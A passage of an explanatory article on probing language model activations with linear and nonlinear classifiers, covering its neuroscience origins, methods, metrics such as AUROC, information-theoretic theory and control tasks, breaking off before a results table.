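# Linear and nonlinear probes of large language model activations

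## How a probe reads a model's hidden states

A probe is a small classifier or regressor that predicts a property of a text from the internal activations of a larger model. Researchers train the probe and leave the larger model's weights fixed. The probe can target almost any property for which labels exist, such as whether a noun is plural, where a city lies, whether a statement is true, or whether a request seeks help with a cyberattack. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and adds a constant. A nonlinear probe, often a small neural network, can also draw curved boundaries or use products of those numbers. When a probe predicts the property well on texts outside its training data, researchers say the property is decodable from the activations by that kind of probe.

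Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, use probes to find out which properties a model represents and at what depth. Companies that run language models use them as monitors that need little extra computation. A model already computes its activations while processing a request, so running the probe is the only extra computation (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*).

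### Origins

Neuroscientists used a similar method years earlier. Haxby (2001) and his team used functional MRI to record responses in part of the brain's visual system while people looked at faces, cats, five categories of man-made objects and nonsense pictures. Each category produced a distinct pattern of response, and the team could still identify the category from the pattern after excluding the regions that responded to it most strongly. The Cognitive Neuroscience Society counts this as the first demonstration of multivariate pattern analysis. A tutorial on the method, *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016), illustrates why the whole pattern matters. Two classes can overlap heavily in each of two recording channels, yet a line can separate them when the channels are plotted against each other.

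In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the word "probe" to neural network research. They fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of an image-recognition network and compared these classifiers to thermometers, which take readings in many places without changing what they measure. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, a probe on the raw input got 99% of the validation images wrong. The error was 77% for a probe after the eighth of sixteen residual blocks and 31% for a probe after the last.

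Each layer computes its output from the layer before it, so it cannot hold more information about the image than that layer did (the data processing inequality). But the information becomes easier to extract with depth. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of an image file. The dump holds more information, but people can readily interpret only the photograph. A linear probe's accuracy therefore measures how usable a layer's information is to a linear classifier. That usability need not come from training. When Alain and Bengio probed a small digit-recognition network before any training, its random layers had already cut the test error from 8% to 2%.

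### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms each token's vector on its own. The vector for "bat" might start with features of both sport and animals, then lose the animal features if "baseball" appears earlier in the text. After the last layer, the model turns the vectors into probabilities for the next token.

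Layers add to a token's vector and do not replace it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. For one token it grows layer by layer as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding, $a_\ell$ is the output of the attention part of layer $\ell$, and $m_\ell$ is the output of its feed-forward part. Whatever a layer writes stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Attention copies information from one token's stream into another's, and in models of the GPT type it copies only forwards, from earlier tokens to later ones. The stream at the last token can therefore carry information about the entire text.

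An activation, or hidden state, is the vector $h_\ell$ for one token at one layer. Qwen2.5 3B, a small model by current standards, has 36 layers and 2,048 numbers in each vector, so a text of 1,000 tokens produces about 74 million numbers. A probe normally uses only a small fraction of these numbers.

The model is frozen if its weights do not change while the probe learns. Alain and Bengio ensure this by blocking the probe's gradient, the signal that determines how each weight should change, from reaching the model. Saving the activations first and training the probe on the saved copy has the same effect. If the model were not frozen, training could change its activations to make the probe more accurate, and the probe's score would then describe the altered model.

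### The procedure

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether Llama-2 models represent where places are, and their experiment follows the usual steps for probing. They collected the names, latitudes and longitudes of 39,585 places, such as Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea. They ran each name through the model and saved the residual stream at the name's last token, at every layer. With $n$ names and $d$ numbers per activation, each layer yields a table of $n$ rows and $d$ columns. They then fitted one probe per layer on some of the rows and tested it on the rest.

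The choice of token position affects how well a probe works. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probes properties of single words using the last token of each word. For whole sentences, the closing punctuation often works better than the final word. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which examines true and false statements, uses activations from the full stop. At the last word, the largest differences between activations sometimes reflected the word itself, so statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true. Gurnee and Tegmark predicted the dates of news headlines better from an appended full stop than from the headline's own last token. For longer texts, researchers need a rule for combining many vectors into one score, such as averaging over tokens. The best layer also varies, and researchers commonly try several.

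Researchers then test the probe on held-out data. *The Geometry of Truth* trains on a random 80% of a dataset and tests on the remaining 20%. Any step that learns from data should use only the training portion, even if it hardly looks like learning. For instance, *World Properties without World Models* (2026) computes the averages for rescaling the activations from the training portion alone. Tuning settings requires a third portion of data or repeated splits within the training portion.

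A probe tested on a random split can still appear to have found a map that the model doesn't have. If the model's activations record only which country a place is in, the probe can score well by learning each country's average coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark checked for this by holding out entire countries. They scored each prediction by the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to the true location than that prediction was, so 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For the largest model, the average error was 0.071 with a random split and 0.164 for countries absent from the probe's training data. The probe put the held-out countries in roughly the right position relative to the rest of the map, but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark regard this as weak evidence that the model has a real map and that the probe memorises the conversion into human coordinates.

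### Three linear probes

For a yes-or-no property, a common choice is logistic regression:

$$s = w \cdot h + b, \qquad p = \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

The vector $w$ holds one weight for each number in the activation $h$, and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ squeezes the score $s$ into a probability between 0 and 1. Take an imaginary model with only two numbers per activation, and a probe with $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -0.5$. The activation $h = (0.8, 0.3)$ gets the score

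$$2 \times 0.8 - 1 \times 0.3 - 0.5 = 0.8$$

and the probability $1/(1+e^{-0.8}) \approx 0.69$. An activation at $(0.2, 0.6)$ gets a score of $-0.7$ and a probability of 0.33. The line $2h_1 - h_2 = 0.5$ separates "yes" from "no", and on it the probability is exactly one half. With thousands of coordinates the line becomes a flat hyperplane, but the arithmetic is the same.

Training means finding the $w$ and $b$ that minimise a loss. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), which probes for whether a sentence is grammatical, uses the standard one:

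$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big] + \alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the label of example $i$, either 0 or 1. The activation with probability 0.69 adds 0.37 to the sum inside the average if its label is 1 and 1.17 if its label is 0, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes. The last term penalises large weights, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly. The problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a false minimum. For more than two classes, Alain and Bengio compute one score per class and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which generalises $\sigma$.

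The difference-of-means probe requires no optimisation. Average the activations of the positive examples to get $\mu^+$, average those of the negative examples to get $\mu^-$, and use

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-, \qquad s = \theta \cdot h$$

after subtracting the overall mean from the data. *The Geometry of Truth*, which calls this mass-mean probing, gives a reason to prefer it over logistic regression in some circumstances. Suppose that a true statement moves the activation by $t = +1$ along the direction $(1, 0)$ and a false one by $t = -1$. Suppose also that some unrelated feature, perhaps how familiar the topic is, moves it by a varying amount $f$ along $(1, 1)$. The activation is then $(t + f,\ f)$. If $f$ averages zero for both kinds of statement, the difference of means points along $(1, 0)$, the direction in which truth moves the activation. As a classifier it does badly, because its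 score is proportional to $t + f$ and goes wrong whenever $f$ outweighs $t$. The weights $(1, -1)$ cancel $f$ and recover $t$ exactly, and logistic regression will tend towards them. So the best weights for telling two classes apart need not point in the direction along which the model stores the difference.

The two methods become more similar when $\theta$ is replaced with $\Sigma^{-1}\theta$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each class. This correction tilts the boundary to allow for interfering features and produces the linear discriminant that the statistician Ronald Fisher described in 1936. *The Geometry of Truth* applies the correction only when the test data come from the same dataset as the training data, since a different dataset may have different interference.

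Ridge regression handles numerical targets such as latitude. Stack the activations into a matrix $A$ with one row per example, put the targets in a matrix $Y$, and choose the weights $W$ that minimise the squared error plus a penalty:

$$\lVert Y - AW\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert W\rVert^2, \qquad \hat W = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1}A^\top Y$$

The formula on the right gives the answer without iteration. Li and Subramani also use it for classification, by giving each class a column of zeros and ones in $Y$. Gurnee and Tegmark measure success by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always predicts the average. A ridge probe for the location of places worldwide reached an $R^2$ of 0.911 at 60% of the depth of the largest Llama-2 model.

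### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

A classification probe outputs a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a case counts as positive. Suppose a probe for harmful requests gives four harmful requests scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless ones scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, it wrongly flags one of the five harmless requests, a false positive rate of 20%, and misses one of the four harmful ones, a false negative rate of 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false positive but increases the false negative rate to 50%.

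AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises the ranking without a threshold. It is the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. The example has $4 \times 5 = 20$ positive-negative pairs. The harmful requests at 0.9 and 0.8 each outrank all five harmless ones, the one at 0.6 outranks four, and the one at 0.3 outranks three. The AUROC is therefore 17/20, or 0.85. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

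A probe can rank answers better than another detector and still do worse at flagging bad ones at a fixed threshold. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) built probes that detect claims in a model's answer that its source passages do not support. On a benchmark of 2,700 answers, their best probe reached an AUROC, which measures ranking, of 0.894, against 0.864 for a detector that uses only the text. But at a threshold of 0.5, the probe had an F1 of 0.763 and the text detector 0.792. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that deserve the flag with the share of bad answers caught. Neither metric measures calibration, which is whether an output of 0.69 corresponds to a 69% chance of being right.

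### Preprocessing folds into the probe

Many probes rescale or compress the activations before fitting, which can make a linear probe look more elaborate than it is. Rathmayr and colleagues run an "observer" model over the passages, the question and the finished answer, and average the observer's middle-layer activations over the tokens of the answer. From the resulting vector $h$ they compute a score in three steps:

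$$z = S^{-1}(h - \mu), \qquad x = P^\top z, \qquad s = v^\top x + c$$

Standardisation comes first. It subtracts the training mean $\mu$ and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, which sits on the diagonal of the matrix $S$. Principal component analysis (PCA) then keeps only the 512 directions along which the training data vary most, the columns of $P$. Logistic regression with weights $v$ and constant $c$ does the rest. Substituting each formula into the next gives

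$$s = \tilde w^\top h + \tilde b, \qquad \tilde w = S^{-1}Pv, \qquad \tilde b = c - \tilde w^\top\mu$$

which is again a weighted sum of the original coordinates plus a constant, or in mathematical terms a single affine map. Scoring an answer takes one dot product and less than half a millisecond. The observer's own pass over the text takes 60 to 198 milliseconds.

The extra steps change the fitted weights. A coordinate that varies on a scale of 50 needs a weight of only 0.02 to have the same influence as a coordinate on a scale of 1 with a weight of 1, so a penalty on large weights barely affects it. Standardisation puts all coordinates on the same scale. Differences in scale can be very large. Li and Subramani measured activations as large as about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B, while those of Llama 3 8B stayed around 30 to 40.

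PCA limits overfitting. With all 5,120 coordinates of the largest observer, the probe had an AUROC of 0.9995 on its 15,090 training answers but only 0.801 on the test answers. With 512 components, its test AUROC was 0.894. Tuning the probe's penalty works about as well as PCA. When Rathmayr and colleagues kept every coordinate and tuned the penalty on the training data, the four observers scored between 0.886 and 0.900, slightly above the 0.879 to 0.894 they scored with PCA and the default penalty. Rathmayr and colleagues chose 512 components by looking at test results, which is normally a reason to distrust a result, but using anywhere from 256 to 1,024 components changed the AUROC by at most 0.007.

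A fitted probe is specific to one model, one layer, and even one numerical format. During development, Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally ran the observer at a different precision from the one they had used for fitting, and the AUROC dropped by 0.02 to 0.16.

### When a straight line is not enough

No choice of weights lets a linear probe detect some properties that depend on how two coordinates combine. For example, if the label is positive when the product of the two coordinates is positive, then the activations $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ are positive examples, while $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ are negative.

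A linear probe would need $w_1 + w_2 + b > 0$ and $-w_1 - w_2 + b > 0$ for the positive points, and adding these gives $b > 0$. For the negative points it would need $w_1 - w_2 + b < 0$ and $-w_1 + w_2 + b < 0$, which add up to $b < 0$. These contradict each other, so no line separates the classes, and a line can classify at most three of the four points correctly. Both class means are $(0, 0)$, so the difference-of-means probe has $\theta = 0$ and gives every point the same score. Logistic regression learns zero weights and gives each point a probability of 0.5.

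The activations do contain the label, however. If the probe receives the product $h_1h_2$ as a third coordinate, the weights $(0, 0, 1)$ classify all four points correctly. If a later layer of the model computed the product and added it to the residual stream, a linear probe would fail at the earlier layer and succeed at the later one, although the later layer contains no new information. This example illustrates Alain and Bengio's point about depth. The same problem arises in brain imaging. Kragel, Carter and Huettel (2012), in *What Makes a Pattern?*, used simulations to show that nonlinear classifiers can extract information about interactions within a brain region, and noted that published studies had relied extensively on linear ones.

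In practice researchers rarely know which products to supply, so they let a small neural network find them. The usual choice is a multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one hidden layer:

$$f(h) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1h + b_1) + b_2$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Two hidden units are enough to classify the four points. One computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2)$, the other computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h_1 - h_2)$, and the probe adds the results and subtracts 1 to get a score. When the coordinates have the same sign, one unit outputs 2 and the other 0, so the score is $+1$. When the signs differ, both output 0 and the score is $-1$.

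Real MLP probes are much larger. Li and Subramani use 64 hidden units, and Gurnee and Tegmark use 256. For a single output on activations of 4,096 numbers, a linear probe has 4,097 adjustable parameters and an MLP with 256 hidden units has 1,049,089. The extra parameters make it much easier for the MLP to memorise its training examples. Unlike training a linear probe, training an MLP is also not a convex problem, so two runs from different random starting points can end in different probes. Kramár and colleagues found this variation large enough to exploit, so they train the same design from many starting points and look for the probes that fit validation data best.

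## Theory: what a successful readout can and cannot show

### The data-processing argument

Researchers often describe a successful probe as evidence that a model's activations contain information about a property. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) took that description literally and concluded that it makes most probing results trivial.

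Information theory measures uncertainty about a label $Y$ by its entropy,

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a label that never varies. The conditional entropy $H(Y\mid h)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once an ideal predictor has seen the activation $h$. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

$$I(Y;h) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid h)$$

Nobody has an ideal predictor, but a trained probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information between $h$ and $Y$. The probe's expected log loss $H_q(Y\mid h)$ cannot fall below $H(Y\mid h)$, so the bound is $H(Y) - H_q(Y\mid h)$. A probe with lower loss gives a tighter bound. Pimentel and colleagues therefore advised researchers to use the best probe they could train, however large, at a time when most researchers preferred simple ones.

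However, the same framework gives the answer without training a probe. By the data processing inequality, the activations cannot hold more information about $Y$ than the text $X$ does, so $I(Y;h) \le I(Y;X)$. If different texts always produce different activations, an inverse function can recover the text from the activations, and the same inequality gives $I(Y;X) \le I(Y;h)$. The activations then hold exactly as much information about parts of speech as the text does. A perfect probe would therefore measure how far sentences determine parts of speech, which is a property of English and is the same for any such model.

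The argument assumes that no two texts have the same activations. Pimentel and colleagues call this assumption mild because there are only countably many sentences and a continuous space has room for all of them. They ignore the rounding of numbers in a computer, which leaves a vector of fixed length with finitely many possible values. Some very long texts must therefore have the same activations, but this hardly weakens the argument for ordinary sentences.

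Their experiments compared BERT, an early language model from Google, with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. In English, uncertainty about a word's part of speech (its entropy) is 3.61 bits. The best probe on fastText vectors reduced this to 0.39 bits and the best probe on BERT reduced it to 0.23, a gain of 4.4% of the original 3.61. BERT did better in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations, such as whether a word is the subject of a verb, BERT's largest gain over fastText was 12%.

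In the other six languages, the estimated gain for parts of speech was zero or negative. A true gain cannot be negative, because BERT's vector for a word determines which word it is. The negative estimates arose because probes trained on limited data fall short of the ideal predictor by different amounts for different kinds of vector. So even these estimates partly reflect how easily a probe can learn from each kind. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged this and urged the field to define "ease of extraction" properly.

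### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supplied a definition that fits the purpose. They replace the ideal predictor with the best predictor from a stated family $\mathcal V$, such as all linear probes:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid h) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[h](Y)\big]$$

Here $f[h](Y)$ is the probability that predictor $f$ assigns to the correct label after seeing $h$, and the infimum is the lowest average loss that the family can reach or approach. $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)$ is the same quantity for predictors that see no activation. The usable information, or $\mathcal V$-information, is

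$$I_{\mathcal V}(h\to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid h)$$

The family must allow predictors to ignore their input, which a linear probe can do by setting its weights to zero. This condition guarantees that $\mathcal V$-information is never negative.

In the earlier four-point example, the label depends on whether two coordinates have the same sign. If all four points are equally likely, the label's entropy and its mutual information with the coordinates are both 1 bit. Logistic regression does best by predicting a probability of one half at every point, so its loss is 1 bit and the linear $\mathcal V$-information is 0. A probe that can multiply the coordinates can make its loss arbitrarily small, so the $\mathcal V$-information for that family is 1 bit.

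When $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. When the target is numerical and $\mathcal V$ contains linear functions with Gaussian errors of fixed variance, it equals $R^2$ multiplied by the variance of the target. Gurnee and Tegmark's $R^2$ for geographic locations was therefore already a measure of usable information.

Unlike mutual information, $\mathcal V$-information can increase when a model processes its input. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text. A reader who can't decrypt the message can use almost none of that information. Decryption makes it usable, much as depth did in Alain and Bengio's image network.

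This answers the data-processing argument, but it makes the result depend on the choice of probe family. Someone building a monitor can choose whichever family the monitor will use, while someone studying the model needs a reason to think that the family resembles what later layers can do. Pimentel and colleagues concede that simple probes may show whether information is in a form that later parts of a system can easily use.

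$\mathcal V$-information also assumes unlimited training data, and in practice a probe with thousands of weights may have only a few hundred examples. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, account for this by measuring how much a learner gains from the activations after seeing $N$ examples. The gain starts at zero and, under standard conditions, approaches the $\mathcal V$-information as $N$ grows. In between it can be negative. Suppose two fair coins are independent, but a learner begins with the belief that they match with probability 2/3. Guessing one coin without seeing the other costs 1 bit on average. Seeing the other coin raises the cost to

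$$\tfrac12\log_2\tfrac32 + \tfrac12\log_2 3 \approx 1.085$$

so the information is $-0.085$ bits. Pimentel and Cotterell found the same effect in real probes. With very few examples, the probes overfitted BERT's long vectors and predicted worse than a simple distribution over labels that ignored the vectors.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Many interpretability researchers infer the linear representation hypothesis from the success of linear probes. Under this hypothesis, a network represents each property as a direction in activation space, and an activation is a sum of such vectors, $h = \sum_i c_i$, with one vector $c_i$ for each concept present in the text. If a model works this way, linear probes should succeed. But their success doesn't show that the model works this way, because a linear probe can also succeed on activations in which the property is a minor by-product of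 something else.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, make this point with random features. Take an input and compute $d$ random nonlinear functions of it, without training anything. If $d$ is large enough, some weighted sum of these functions will approximate almost any smooth property of the input. A sufficient number is

$$d \ge \frac{k\,K^2B^2}{\epsilon\,\delta}$$

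where $k$ is the number of properties, $K$ is the largest value a random function can take, $B$ bounds how complicated the properties are, $\epsilon$ is the squared error one is willing to accept, and $\delta$ is the probability of an unlucky draw. The proof resembles the reasoning behind opinion polls. A suitable property equals a weighted average over infinitely many random functions, and a sample of $d$ of them estimates that average with a squared error proportional to $1/d$.

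The result guarantees that good weights exist, though a probe may need many labelled examples to find them. It helps explain why Alain and Bengio's untrained network made digits easier to classify. Therefore, a high linear probe score alone does not show that training gave the model a direction for the property.

### Three further measurements

Kutluozen and colleagues define a stricter standard, which they call a linear world model. Activations meet it if most of their variance can be explained by a linear function of the properties in question. They propose three ways to check this.

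Reverse predictivity swaps the probe's input and output. It uses linear regression to predict the activations from the properties and reports the share of the activations' variance that the regression explains. Suppose an activation has ten uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, and two of them are exactly the properties of interest. A normal (forward) probe recovers both properties with an $R^2$ of 1. The reverse $R^2$ is 0.2, since the properties explain two coordinates out of ten. As the number of unrelated coordinates grows, the reverse $R^2$ approaches zero while the forward $R^2$ stays at 1.

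Spectral concentration measures whether the properties line up with the main directions of variation. It is the average share of each leading principal component's variance that a linear function of the properties explains, using as many components as there are independent properties and rescaling each to equal variance. The transfer test trains a probe under one set of conditions and applies it under another, for example to the same scenes drawn in a different style.

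Kutluozen and colleagues examined how these measures behave in a simulation where the truth is known. They drew points from a square, turned each point's two coordinates into 256 numbers with a fixed random formula, and fed those numbers to small neural networks. They left some networks untrained and trained others to predict the original coordinates through a linear output, in some cases with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. For the transfer test, they trained probes on points near the centre of the square and tested them on points further out. The results below are for a width of 1,024.

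| Network | Forward $R^2$ | Reverse $R^2$ | Spectral concentration | $R^2$ on outer points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, with weight decay | 1.000 | 0.99 | about 1 | 1.00 |
| Trained, no weight decay | 1.000 | 0.78 | about 1 | 1.00 |
| Random weights | 1.000 | about 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

The forward probe cannot distinguish the three networks. At this width, only reverse predictivity clearly separates all three, although spectral concentration also separates trained from random networks well at narrower widths. Kutluozen and colleagues suggest that weight decay matters because reading a property from a direction with little variance requires large output weights, which the penalty discourages. But they applied the penalty to every weight, so the simulation does not isolate this cause.

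Their tests on real models used vision networks, mainly vision transformers. One test used computer-drawn scenes with people and animals in known positions. A linear probe for the positions had an $R^2$ of 0.91 on DINOv3, a Meta vision model with 768 numbers per activation, and 0.66 on the same architecture with random weights. Random features did not match the trained model at this width, but they came closer than a reader of probing papers might expect. The reverse $R^2$ was 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for the random one.

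A few properties cannot explain all the variance of a rich representation, so these reverse scores should be compared with the maximum possible score. That maximum is the share of variance in the leading principal components, counting one component per independent property. In one drawing style, DINOv3 reached 35% of the maximum and the random network 5%. When probes trained on one style were tested on the other, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for DINOv3 and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random network. Pretraining added structure related to the positions, but most of the variance in the activations had other sources.

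A low reverse score is weak evidence against a probe that targets a single property. A language model represents thousands of things at once, and whether a request is harmful may account for very little of the total variance even if the model represents it along a straight line. Kutluozen and colleagues point out that the measure also gives low scores to properties that a model encodes faithfully along a curve. Positions were easier to decode from the largest DINOv3 model than from the smallest (a forward $R^2$ of 0.914 against 0.855), but the largest had a lower reverse $R^2$ (0.169 against 0.257). Kutluozen and colleagues did not test language models, but they name Gurnee and Tegmark's probes for space and time as candidates for such a test.

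### Does the architecture favour linear directions?

One earlier explanation for linear representations in language models is that next-token prediction and gradient descent together favour them. A more recent one is based on the architecture. Attention copies information between tokens by multiplying activations by a fixed matrix, and the final layer multiplies activations by another matrix to score the possible next tokens. In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) claim that any property that passes through such a linear step must occupy the same subspace in every context.

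The proof is short. If a step with matrix $W$ passes on the property, then some weighted sum of its outputs gives the property's value:

$$\phi^\top W h = w^\top h, \qquad w = W^\top\phi$$

The matrix $W$ is the same for every text, and so is $w$. "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" can produce very different activations $h$, but if both express the same property to the same degree, $w^\top h$ must be equal for both.

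The theorem assumes much of what it is meant to explain, because it applies only to "communicable" features, which are linearly decodable by definition. It therefore shows that if a linear step can read a property, a fixed set of weights reads it in every context. It gives no reason to expect truth or harmfulness to be such a property. Transformers also contain nonlinear steps. The feed-forward parts can combine coordinates as an MLP probe does, and attention multiplies two activations together to determine which tokens to copy from. Saurez and colleagues accept that features used to choose tokens may not follow their theorem.

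The weights that read a property also need not point in the direction in which the property moves the activation, as in the earlier example of true and false statements. Saurez and colleagues nevertheless claim that the activation for a word such as "France" is proportional to the corresponding feature's direction. Their evidence supports a weaker version of this claim. On four datasets with Llama 3 8B, between 86% and 98% of attention heads produced a vector for a class word that was more similar to descriptions of its own class than to descriptions of other classes.

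In their most informative experiment, they trained a two-layer transformer to do division modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual linear output layer. The MLP answered about 95% of validation problems correctly, while a linear probe on the same activations answered about 20% correctly. The linear probe also succeeded in some training runs, where the model arranged the numbers in a circle. A model can therefore rely on information that a linear probe mostly misses. The experiment is weaker evidence about standard models, because a linear output layer that gives correct answers is already a successful linear probe for those answers.

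### Which nonlinear probes have a principled basis?

If linear probes can miss information that a model uses, researchers need some basis for choosing among nonlinear ones. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, start from the fact that a model's coordinates are partly arbitrary. For example, doubling a coordinate of the final activation and halving the output weights that multiply it leaves the model's outputs unchanged. More generally, Lee and Kondor prove that if two models have linear output layers, final activations of the same length and identical outputs, then, under some technical conditions, an invertible linear map converts one model's final activations into the other's. If the output layers include bias terms, the map can also include a shift, making it affine.

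They conclude that a family of probes should not depend on the choice of coordinates. After any affine change of coordinates, each probe should have a counterpart in the family that gives every input the same score as before. They also require the family to be shallow, meaning that its scores form a finite-dimensional vector space. A nonzero family that meets both requirements must consist of all polynomials up to some fixed degree. Degree 1 gives linear probes. Degree 2 adds squares and products of pairs of coordinates, which is enough for the four-point example.

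A full degree-2 probe on 4,096 coordinates has 8,394,753 weights. Lee and Kondor therefore prefer probes with only a few products, the simplest being

$$s = (u\cdot h + a)(v\cdot h + b) + w\cdot h + c$$

which has 12,291 weights. A change of coordinates turns this into another probe of the same form. The same is not true of probes that save weights by using only a few products of individual coordinates. If the axes rotate by 45 degrees, the single product $h_1h_2$ becomes a difference of two squares, and in thousands of dimensions a short list of products can become a very long one.

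The theorem excludes MLP probes only because it requires a family of probes to form a finite-dimensional vector space. The family of MLPs with 256 hidden units is just as independent of the coordinates, since an MLP can absorb an affine change of coordinates into the weights of its first layer. But adding two such MLPs generally gives one with 512 hidden units. Lee and Kondor's own lightweight probes are not closed under addition either, although they do lie inside the finite-dimensional space of degree-2 polynomials. A researcher who measures simplicity in some other way could reasonably choose an MLP.

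Coordinate independence is also a property of the probe family, not of the fitting procedure. If fitting penalizes large weights, rescaling the activations can change which probe the same data produces, even though the family still contains an equivalent of the original probe. Lee and Kondor prove the symmetry only for the final layer, and they note that middle layers, where many probes work best, may have other symmetries and so justify other families.

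Products help on some language tasks. A verb agrees with its subject when both are singular or both are plural, which is the same structure as the four-point example. Lee and Kondor combined linear-probe scores from the two words in Pythia-410m, a small open model. A probe with one product detected agreement with an AUROC of 0.955, compared with 0.755 for a linear combination.

### Building probes from the structure of a sentence

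The sum of concepts in the linear representation hypothesis has a problem with order. If a model simply added a vector for "linguist" to a vector for "chef", then "the linguist will see the chef" and "the chef will see the linguist" would get the same activation. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, propose that models bind each word, called a filler, to its position in the sentence, called a role:

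$$h \approx W\,\mathrm{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i r_i^\top\Big) + b$$

The product $f_i r_i^\top$ is a table containing every product of a filler coordinate with a role coordinate, and $\mathrm{vec}$ lists the entries of the summed table as one long vector. Let "linguist" be $(1,2)$, "chef" $(3,1)$, the subject role $(1,0)$ and the object role $(0,1)$. Leaving out the verb, the two sentences give

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

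whereas adding the fillers gives $(4,3)$ for both. Multiplying either table by $(1,0)^\top$ returns the subject.

This structure can be used to build linear probes. Zhang and McCoy first fit the fillers, roles, $W$ and $b$ to a model's activations. To find the subject, they approximately invert $W$, extract the filler in the subject role, and compare it with the vector for each word. These three steps are linear, so together they are an ordinary linear probe. The same fitted fillers yield the probes for the verb and the object.

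The constructed probes were about as accurate as trained ones in three language models, including Qwen3-8B, and three sentence-embedding models. But the tests used only sentences of the form "the … will … the …", with 77 occupations and five verbs. The method also does not reduce the need for labels, because fitting requires knowing which word fills which role.

The fit predicts activations from known content, as reverse predictivity does. Its $R^2$ was above 0.90 for the embedding models but only above 0.60 for the language models. The three chosen words completely determine each sentence, so the variance the formula didn't explain must come from interactions between the words or from an imperfect fit. Binding is thus a reasonable approximation for these sentences, and Zhang and McCoy leave sentences with more varied structure to future work.

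They also trained small recurrent networks, an older language architecture, to copy or reverse sequences of six numbers. In some of these networks, both the trained and the constructed linear probes had trouble identifying the numbers at certain positions. Yet every network performed its task perfectly, so its decoder could recover all six numbers from the same hidden state.

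## Control experiments: is the information in the model or learned by the probe

A probe for parts of speech can score well without detecting any grammatical information that the model has computed. An activation usually reveals which word it belongs to, and most English words have one main part of speech. A probe with enough parameters can therefore memorize each word's part of speech from its training examples, such as "the" as a determiner and "chef" as a noun. The probe then uses the activation only to identify the word, and supplies the part of speech itself. Probes for longer texts can take a similar shortcut. If most of the harmful requests in the training data contain words like "bomb", a probe for harmful requests can score well by detecting those words.

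Usable information, described in the previous section, measures only how well a family of probes can predict the label, so it doesn't show whether the information is in the model or learned by the probe. Researchers test this with control experiments, in which they change the labels, the model or the text and see how the probe's score changes.

### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how well a probe can memorise by giving it a second task with arbitrary labels. They worked with ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. They assigned each distinct word (word type) one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, in proportion to how often each tag occurs in real text, and used that tag for every occurrence of the word. If "run" is assigned the adjective tag, it has that tag in both "a long run" and "they run". A probe can predict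 these labels only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. It can still do well on new sentences, because most of their words also occur in the training data.

Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

The results for ELMo's first layer, in percent, were:

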